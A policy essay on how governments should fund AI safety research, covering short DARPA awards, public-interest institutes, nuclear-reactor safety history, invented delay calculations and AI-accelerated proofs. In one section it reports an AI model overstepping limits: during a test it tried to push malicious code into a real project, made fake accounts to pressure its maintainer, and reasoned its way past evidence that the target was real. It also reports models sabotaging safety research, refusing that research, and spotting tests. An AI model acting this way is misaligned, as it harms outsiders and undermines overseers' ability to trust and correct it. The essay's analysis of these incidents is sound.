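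DARPA revises its list of topics because AI research changes quickly, and the record of AI safety supports that reason. Evaluation awareness went from a theoretical worry to a practical obstacle within about a year, and a five-year programme fixed in 2023 might have missed it. A new list also affects only new projects, and work on a broad question can continue under a new heading each time the list changes. The short awards are probably a greater threat to long-term work than the changing list, because even a team whose topic stays on the list must compete for money again after a year.

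A funder could set different timetables for different problems. It could revise its list of problems that depend on current systems once every six months. It could also give a few teams five years for questions that will probably outlast those systems, such as under what conditions several monitors will fail together. Those teams could still report each year on whether the use for their research had changed, without having to change their question every time it did.

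## What can public-interest research institutes add?

Some people would rather put public money into public-interest research institutes because a team that spends five years on one question needs an employer that will still want the answer at the end. Companies change their plans, and university groups depend on the next grant.

These institutes take several forms. AISI is a research organisation within a British government department, so ministers set its budget and can change its mission. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and investigates their failures, chooses its own questions but relies on donors for money and on companies for access. A funder can also create a new body, as ARIA tried to do in 2025. The funder can then write the body's rules before anyone has a stake in weakening them, but the body starts with no staff, data or reputation.

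Supporters claim that institutes are independent and long-lasting, can examine systems and secrets closed to most outsiders, and publish results companies would rather keep quiet. The claim about independence doesn't depend on any model of innovation, because an institute with no AI product to sell loses no customers when an AI model fails a test. The claim about publication is economic, because bad news about a company's AI model harms that company while its competitors learn from it for free. Continuity matters most under the linear model, since TRACES found long delays between undirected research and innovation, although use-inspired research also takes time. The claim about access draws on the chain-linked model, in which researchers learn what to study from failed designs.

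### Reactor safety and the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. As utilities ordered larger reactors in the 1960s, the AEC's safety advisers began to worry that a broken pipe could let the cooling water escape. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after a reactor shuts down, so the core could melt. In 1967 a task force concluded that the containment building might not hold if the core melted. Safety therefore depended on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water after a leak, but engineers had little experimental evidence that it would work.

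The AEC had planned since the early 1960s to build a test reactor in Idaho, called LOFT, where researchers could stage such an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over as regulator, blames LOFT's long delays on weak management, a design change and reduced funding. The AEC moved money from LOFT and other safety research to the fast breeder reactor, which its chairman called "a priority national goal", despite objections from its own regulatory staff.

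In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests. They heated a simulated core 9 inches long (a power reactor's was 144 inches), let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The apparatus was so unlike a real reactor that the test proved little about one. But nobody had expected the result, which cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict such accidents.

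The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and withheld information from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim rules for emergency cooling, a step it had decided on before its own task force finished studying the problem. News of the tests spread anyway, and critics called for the 11 plants then operating to close. Public hearings began in January 1972 and took up 135 days over a year and a half. The transcript ran to more than 22,000 pages and showed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the rules. The final rules made small but important changes to the interim ones, but by then the AEC had lost much of its credibility.

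The AEC had two of the advantages people claim for institutes. Its researchers had access to the technology and nearly 20 years of experience with safety experiments, and they found the problem themselves. But the AEC also wanted to build reactors, so it cut their funding and hid their results.

Congress abolished the AEC in the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* because it found that regulation should be separate from the agency's other work. The NRC opened in January 1975 with its own research office. Congress wanted the office to do "confirmatory" research, which meant checking whether reactors were as safe as their builders claimed, not designing better ones. The separation was incomplete, because the act also required the new energy development agency to support safety research, and LOFT stayed at one of that agency's laboratories.

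In December 1978, researchers at LOFT finally staged a large loss of coolant with a nuclear core about five and a half feet tall. The emergency water reached the core, and the fuel stayed cooler than they had predicted. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing water and reduced the flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million curies in the reactor.

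### What separate research changed and what it missed

The tests at LOFT and elsewhere largely settled the dispute over emergency cooling. In 1988 the NRC drew on this research to let companies calculate a reactor's response realistically, without some of the very pessimistic assumptions in the 1973 rules. Public research had shown that a safety rule was stricter than necessary. Reactor builders had an interest in that finding, so few of their critics would have believed it if it had come from them.

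The NRC's researchers had still concentrated on the wrong accident. The regulator and the industry had assumed that a large broken pipe was the most likely cause of a serious loss of coolant, but a small fault caused the one at Three Mile Island, and the operators made it much worse. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants. In 1977 a valve of the same kind had stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and operators there had also cut off the emergency cooling, though without serious damage. Nobody had collected these reports and passed on the lesson.

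The NRC had also received a more general warning. In 1972 the AEC commissioned Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to study reactor risk. His final report, in 1975, identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. A 1978 review for the NRC cautioned that the agency gave these too little priority in both its research and its regulation. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to study reports from working plants, paid for research on small leaks, and tightened the training and testing of operators.

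The NRC's independence gave the public more trustworthy answers about large pipe breaks, but it didn't lead the agency to ask about small ones. The agency's main question came from the controversy that created it. An AI institute could make the same mistake if it studied only the catastrophes that people already argue about and ignored the minor failures that companies see every day.

### ARIA's cancelled institute

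In June 2025 ARIA invited bids for a single £18 million grant to a British non-profit that would do the machine-learning research for its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA wanted to keep powerful AI inside a secure facility and release only narrower systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. It excluded companies and universities as hosts because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security, though a company could create an affiliated non-profit with a separate board. Applicants needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders and a plan for becoming independent of ARIA.

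ARIA built a test of additionality into the application. Teams had to choose measures of progress and find out how well existing tools performed on them. They then had to predict how their own work would change the scores over two years, after allowing for general improvements in AI.

ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, gave the reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025). Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the capabilities he wanted would arrive "soon by default". After he told colleagues that he would probably choose no team, one of them asked why they did not stop the competition.

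A calculation with invented percentages shows why this forecast mattered so much. If there is an 80 per cent chance that companies will develop the same capabilities in time anyway, even an organisation that is certain to succeed adds something in only 20 per cent of cases. The capabilities must then be worth at least £90 million to justify spending £18 million, or at least £180 million if the organisation has only a 50 per cent chance of success. A good proposal can therefore lose most of its value because of progress elsewhere.

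The case also exposes a weakness in the rule that public money adds something when a company could not profit from a project. Dalrymple expected companies to produce what he needed as a by-product of improving their general-purpose models, whether or not any of them wanted ARIA's system. A funder therefore has to consider what companies will make possible unintentionally, as well as what they will choose to fund.

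ARIA decided to expand its mathematical tools to help verify software, hardware and systems of several AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof of its security, which would build on the success of HACMS. ARIA will publish the tools openly, and he hopes that AI companies will use them to train models that are better at proving things. This could make verification cheaper for everyone, but a public safety programme would then also be helping companies to build more capable models.

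One cancelled competition is weak evidence about institutes in general. ARIA acted on a forecast and never chose a team, so nobody can compare what the organisation would have achieved with what companies did. The forecast looks sound so far, since ARIA now asks applicants to make AI central to writing proofs that would otherwise be out of reach. But the forecast concerned only capabilities, and ARIA had also wanted an organisation with a public mission and strong security, which better commercial models do not provide. The argument also does not extend to an institute that looks for faults in companies' models, because companies will not produce independent criticism of themselves by default.

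ARIA has continued to change the programme, dropping a planned competition for applications in areas such as energy networks, concentrating on cybersecurity, and appointing a new director. Funded teams will now work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they build. This resembles the chain-linked model much more than the original plan did. ARIA's willingness to change course may have saved £18 million, but it would also make ARIA a risky sole funder for an institute that needed ten years of funding.

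### What AISI learned from its own accident

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 during a routine test of AI models' hacking abilities. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test, and had created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says the attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

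The model had described its target as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this was an honest mistake. They resumed the task in a simulation and gradually added evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it kept attacking in every run, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

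Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. The clearly invalid reasons all supported the conclusion that let it continue, and the researchers interpret this pattern as motivated reasoning. This is a problem for companies that monitor a model by reading its reasoning, because the monitor may accept the same bad reasons.

The researchers then put eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios.

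| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
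| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because its output described the results as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs.

The low scores of Anthropic's newer models are also ambiguous, because these models suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this.

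AISI's main contribution was to compare models from two competing companies. Its researchers could read the models' full reasoning, with the safeguards against hacking switched off. Neither company is likely to give the other that access, and few academics could get it from both. But AISI could not establish the cause of the misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours finishing the task too strongly, but say they lack the information about training to check this. On the chain-linked model, AISI can find the fault and describe it precisely, but the company still has to find its cause and redesign the system.

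AISI also publishes less dramatic results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to help with the research. In later AISI tests, two newer models refused less often, but one of them, Mythos Preview, was about twice as likely as the older Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage. A developer could use such findings to decide which model to trust with safety work.

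The incident also tested whether AISI would publish bad news about itself. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that access and the missing safeguards. AISI was investigating an accident that its own test design had made possible, so it had some interest in emphasising the model's faults over its own. But it disclosed the incident within about a week, whereas the AEC had tried to hide its tests. It also gave METR the transcripts for an independent review.

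### Access, pay, politics and duplication

Institutes depend on the companies they examine. UK AISI has described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", so either company can withdraw. Non-profits are in a similar position. METR's agreement with Anthropic to investigate the earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems initially ran for eight weeks and could continue only if both sides agreed, though Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed. So far the companies seem to have tolerated criticism, since Anthropic worked closely with AISI on the Mythos 5 investigation. It would be harder to detect whether an institute was avoiding certain questions because it wanted to be invited back.

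Pay is another difficulty. In 2025 AISI advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, and frontier AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times as much. ARIA's planned non-profit would have had at least £21.6 million for two years, including outside money. Half of that would have paid for 18 researchers over the two years, at £300,000 a year each. Some people accept lower pay for a public mission, but an institute that keeps losing its best staff to the companies it tests can offer little continuity.

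Governments can also change an institute's purpose. In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The department that houses it is also responsible for promoting the British AI industry, which is uncomfortably close to the AEC's double role. Establishing an institute by separate statute gives it some protection. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history of the AEC's breakup, ends in the early 1980s, when the NRC survived an effort to dismantle it. Ministers can reorganise a body within their own department much more easily.

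The objection about duplication is weaker. Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of the July incident on the same day, so two teams did much of the same work. Such duplication is worth funding when the teams might reach different conclusions, as they apparently did about the newer models. Congress gave the NRC a research office for much the same reason. But the teams shared and discussed their findings during the investigation, so where they agree, the second analysis adds less than an independent one would have.

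### Funding an institute or requiring access

A government could instead require companies to open their systems to researchers who already have jobs elsewhere. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed that every company that releases a frontier model should also publish a small "analog" of it, with 0.5 to 5 per cent as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The company would train the analog on the same data, teach it to imitate the larger model, and release it within one to three months for anyone to study.

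Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, justify the requirement with Arrow's argument about underinvestment. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, roughly 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a frontier model. ARIA's £18 million would have paid for more than 200 such analogs.

The proposal works only if discoveries about the small model also apply to the large one. In experiments that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers found ways to suppress unwanted behaviour in one model and successfully transferred them to a larger one. But the smaller model in these experiments was at least an eighth the size of the larger, while an analog might be only one two-hundredth the size of the original. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only in frontier models. The misconduct that AISI studied could well be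 an example, because a small model might fail at the first practical obstacle. AISI could help settle this by asking a company for one analog and comparing it with the original.

In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) suggests compulsory incident reporting as another alternative for the United States. Thallam blames the recent accidents on faulty test environments that long-standing cybersecurity standards could have prevented. Three Mile Island supports the case for reporting, since earlier malfunctions had given warning of the accident, but it also shows that someone has to read the reports.

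| Policy | What outsiders can examine | Who pays most of the cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund an institute with voluntary access | Full models, while companies agree | Taxpayers | Causes that lie in training, and anything a company withholds |
| Give inspectors a legal right of access | Whatever systems and records the law covers | Taxpayers and companies | Faults that the inspectors lack the skill to find |
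| Require analog models | Small models that anyone can download | Companies | Behaviour that appears only in large models |
| Require incident reports | Failures that companies have noticed | Companies | Failures that nobody has recognised |

Requiring access is cheaper for taxpayers than funding an institute, but it cannot fully replace one. The American steamboat inspectors of 1838 had a legal duty to examine boilers but no proper test. AISI has good tests, but its access depends on companies' consent. A government that already pays for such an institute could give it a legal right to examine frontier models and the records of how companies trained them. This would add little to the institute's budget and let its researchers investigate the causes of misconduct like that of Mythos 5.

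## How do short timelines and automated research change the choice?

Short timelines are an argument against slow research, because a safeguard is worth little if it arrives after the disaster. The argument is strongest against theory. TRACES found that undirected research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovations it led to, and Gillen concedes that agent foundations is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. But past delays may be a poor guide, because AI is also changing how long research takes. In autumn 2026, AI models settled mathematical problems that theorists had been unable to settle for decades.

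### What does a delay cost?

Suppose theorists would produce a safeguard worth 10 units after 15 years, and engineers would produce one worth 3 units after 2 years. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody builds a system dangerous enough to require a safeguard. A safeguard that isn't ready by then is worth nothing.

The chance that the need has not arrived after L years is 0.9^L. Theory is therefore worth 10 × 0.9^15, or about 2.1 units, and engineering 3 × 0.9^2, or about 2.4. If the theorists took only 5 years, their work would be worth 5.9. The two programmes are equally valuable when theory takes about 13 years.

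| Yearly chance that the need arrives | Theory after 15 years | Theory after 5 years | Engineering after 2 years | Break-even delay for theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 25.5 years |
| 10% | 2.1 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 13.4 years |
| 20% | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 7.4 years |
| 30% | Under 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 5.4 years |
| 50% | Under 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.7 years |

All these numbers are invented, and the values of 10 and 3 must already allow for the chance of failure. If theory had only the 10 per cent chance of success that Christiano gives ARC's most ambitious goals, a safeguard worth 10 units would count as 1, and engineering would be the better choice at any delay longer than its own.

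The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a late safeguard is worthless. If it kept just over 5 per cent of its value, theory that takes 15 years would beat engineering even at a 10 per cent yearly chance. Late knowledge about boilers was worth far more than that because boats kept exploding, whereas an irreversible loss of control would happen only once. This is a problem for theorists, whose best argument is that some failures allow no second attempt. The more literally a funder takes that argument, the more it matters that the theory arrives in time.

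Uncertainty about timing strengthens the case for theory. Suppose a funder thinks the yearly chance that danger arrives is equally likely to be 5 or 20 per cent. At the average rate of 12.5 per cent, theory that takes 15 years would be worth 1.3 units and engineering 2.3. But if the funder works out the values at each rate and then averages them, theory is worth 2.5 and engineering 2.3. Using the average rate understates the value of slow research, which is worth much more if danger turns out to be distant.

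Slowing AI development also makes theory more valuable. Cutting the yearly chance from 10 to 5 per cent more than doubles the value of theoretical work that takes 15 years, but raises the value of engineering by only about a tenth.

Faster research doesn't necessarily change the comparison. If AI doubled the speed of everything, theory would take 7.5 years and engineering one year, but the yearly chance that the need arrives would rise to 19 per cent. Theory would again be worth 2.1 units and engineering 2.4. Automation favours theory only if it speeds up theorists more than it speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems.

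### How much faster is AI research getting?

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the investigation and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance.

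Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A government trying to estimate the yearly chance in the calculation above would need some of the same information.

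Researchers may be speeding up much more than the models' progress suggests. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly estimates how much more productive researchers must become to double the pace of AI progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so doubling the pace through algorithms alone means finding improvements two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so if labour and experiments matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive, the square of the previous figure. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra puts the gain needed by now at around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

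Theoretical alignment work needs few large experiments, so a similar gain in labour might speed it up more than capabilities research. If theory became four times as fast, while engineering progressed and danger approached twice as fast, theory would take less than 4 years and be worth 4.5 units, compared with 2.4 for engineering. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, whereas a theorist's hardest task may be deciding which questions to ask.

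Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research in October 2026. Its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), says AI was automating parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The next month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He seems to have meant that AI was helping scientists build its successors, and that help can be important before it measurably speeds up overall progress. The situation may also have changed, since Google released several more models that autumn. His interview is weaker evidence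 than the formal assessment, but the assessment covers an earlier model.

The companies may also differ because they measured different things. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump instead of a lasting acceleration, but that the unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

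A test by the research group Epoch AI suggests that AI is still weak at finding new ideas in its own field. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one that researchers had recently published but the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the published technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars of computing. These are early results based on one technique, and AI companies have stronger models than the public ones.

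### What do the new proofs show about theory?

Models have done far better on problems that mathematicians had already stated exactly. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Under the hypothesis, which most experts had assumed was true, the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each variable to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found with no human input.

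In November, both companies released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P ≠ NP. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix grows faster than polynomially with the matrix's size. The determinant, which looks very similar, is easy to compute. Fortnow called this the most important result of the year so far in computational complexity.

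These results are strong evidence that AI can shorten the proving stage of theoretical research, but weaker evidence about the other stages. Leslie Valiant posed the VP and VNP question in the late 1970s, so the models started with a precise statement that people had refined for decades. The models also had Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, and nobody had to turn the answer into a product.

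Suppose the 15 years in the earlier example consist of 5 to state the problem, 6 to prove the theorem and 4 to turn it into a safeguard. If AI made the proof almost instant, theory would still take 9 years. At a 10 per cent yearly chance, theory would be worth 3.9 units, more than engineering. At 20 per cent, it would be worth only 1.3 units, against 1.9 for engineering. For theory to be worth more than engineering at 20 per cent, AI would have to shorten the other stages as well.

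The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also suggests how safety proofs could fail. Many proofs that certain problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer show that those problems are hard. A proof that an AI system cannot evade a safeguard might similarly assume that the system cannot solve some difficult problem. A more capable system could solve that problem, making the proof useless even if no one had found a mistake in it.

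### What should governments buy if proofs become cheap?

One answer is to fund choosing problems, stating them precisely and checking whether the answers apply to real systems, because these stages remain slow. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

Scientists in other fields already report such a shift. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined usage data from Google's Gemini with a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Those who saved time with AI saved just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44 per cent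 of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and that 41 per cent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of it checking AI's output.

The survey is only suggestive for AI safety. It relied on online panels, which may attract frequent users of AI, and most of the study's researchers work for companies that sell AI. Research conditions also differ between fields, since a biologist may wait months for an animal experiment while an alignment researcher can test many ideas on a computer. Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists were leaning towards safer questions, which may matter more for AI safety. If AI makes ordinary projects easy to finish, a funder may need to pay people specifically to look for important problems that nobody has stated well.

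Another answer, less welcome to outside theorists, is that companies will now produce the theory themselves. In the earlier example, a theorem is worth 100 units to society and 5 to the company that pays for it. No company would fund it at a cost of 20, but if AI cuts the cost to 4, the company makes a profit and a grant adds nothing. ARIA cancelled its £18 million competition because of a similar forecast.

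However, the companies chose famous problems in complexity theory, and solving them brought publicity that an obscure theorem about AI monitors would not. Companies also have other uses for the computing power, including research to improve their products. Anthropic's redactions show that a company may withhold findings that could help its competitors, and some alignment theory could well help them. A funder should therefore look at what companies do with their automated theorists, not just at what they could do. If companies start publishing alignment theory regularly, grants to human theorists for the same problems will be hard to justify.

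Outside theorists could reply that they need public computing power to compete. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders have. The figure is loose, but companies do have more, and Codreanu and colleagues note a broader worry that the cost of compute will widen the gap between rich and poor institutions. When AI does much of the work, a grant that pays only for salaries leaves its holder short of compute, which has become the scarce resource.

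Compute alone would not close the gap, because Anthropic made its discoveries with unreleased models. A government would have to negotiate access to them, as DARPA is trying to do through AI Forge. Outsiders can still contribute once a result is public. Within days of OpenAI's refutation, researchers posted simpler proofs. After an internal Anthropic model refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the argument.

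Funding problem statements and checks is the safest of these policies because both remain useful whoever writes the proofs. If companies produce the theory, someone without a product to sell should check whether its assumptions hold. If outsiders produce it with public compute, a company will need evidence that the assumptions hold before it relies on the result. Public compute is worth paying for only when the recipients already have good research questions.

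### Can people check alignment research as they check proofs?

Alignment researchers disagree about whether checking AI systems' research is easy enough for this plan to work. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, including in alignment research. People could then let AI systems do more and more of the research and review the results themselves.

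John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disputed the principle that checking work is generally easier than producing it in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he argued that the most likely route to disaster is that early AI produces alignment work that looks right but isn't, and nobody notices the flaw until people have relied on it to build much more powerful AI. In this scenario, the early AI need not intend to deceive anyone.

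The record of AI progress gives Wentworth's worry some support. In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Yoshua Bengio and Carina Prunkl write that reasoning models have advanced most where answers are easy to verify. Developers can reward a model for correct proofs because a program can check them. If they have to reward it for alignment research that people find convincing, they may repeat the mistake that led chatbots to flatter users. Scientists also seem to accept some AI work less readily. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that academic users of ChatGPT followed up on about a third of its answers, and more often when the request required greater expertise.

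Leike and Wentworth could both be right about different parts of the field. A computer can check whether a theorem about debate follows from its assumptions, and might have caught the error that three university researchers found in an early version. But only experiments with people can establish whether human judges behave as the theorem assumes. The seL4 proof had a similar limit, because it covered the kernel's code but assumed that the hardware worked.

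ARC's research may be easier to automate than research on debate because it gives AI agents a score to improve, which they are good at doing. An AI system could propose thousands of ways to estimate how often a small network does something rare, and each estimate could be checked by running the network many times. For the rarest events in large models, this check takes too much computation, so researchers would have to trust that a method that works on small cases also works on large ones.

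Agent foundations has no comparable score. Researchers in that field often want to find the right definition of something, such as a system that willingly accepts correction, and a proof checker will accept a valid proof even if the definition it relies on is bad. This would be especially dangerous if the AI doing the research were misaligned, because it could choose a definition that allowed its own misconduct. A funder could ask agent-foundations researchers to write their definitions in Lean, then pay a separate team to look for an obviously unsafe system that satisfies them.
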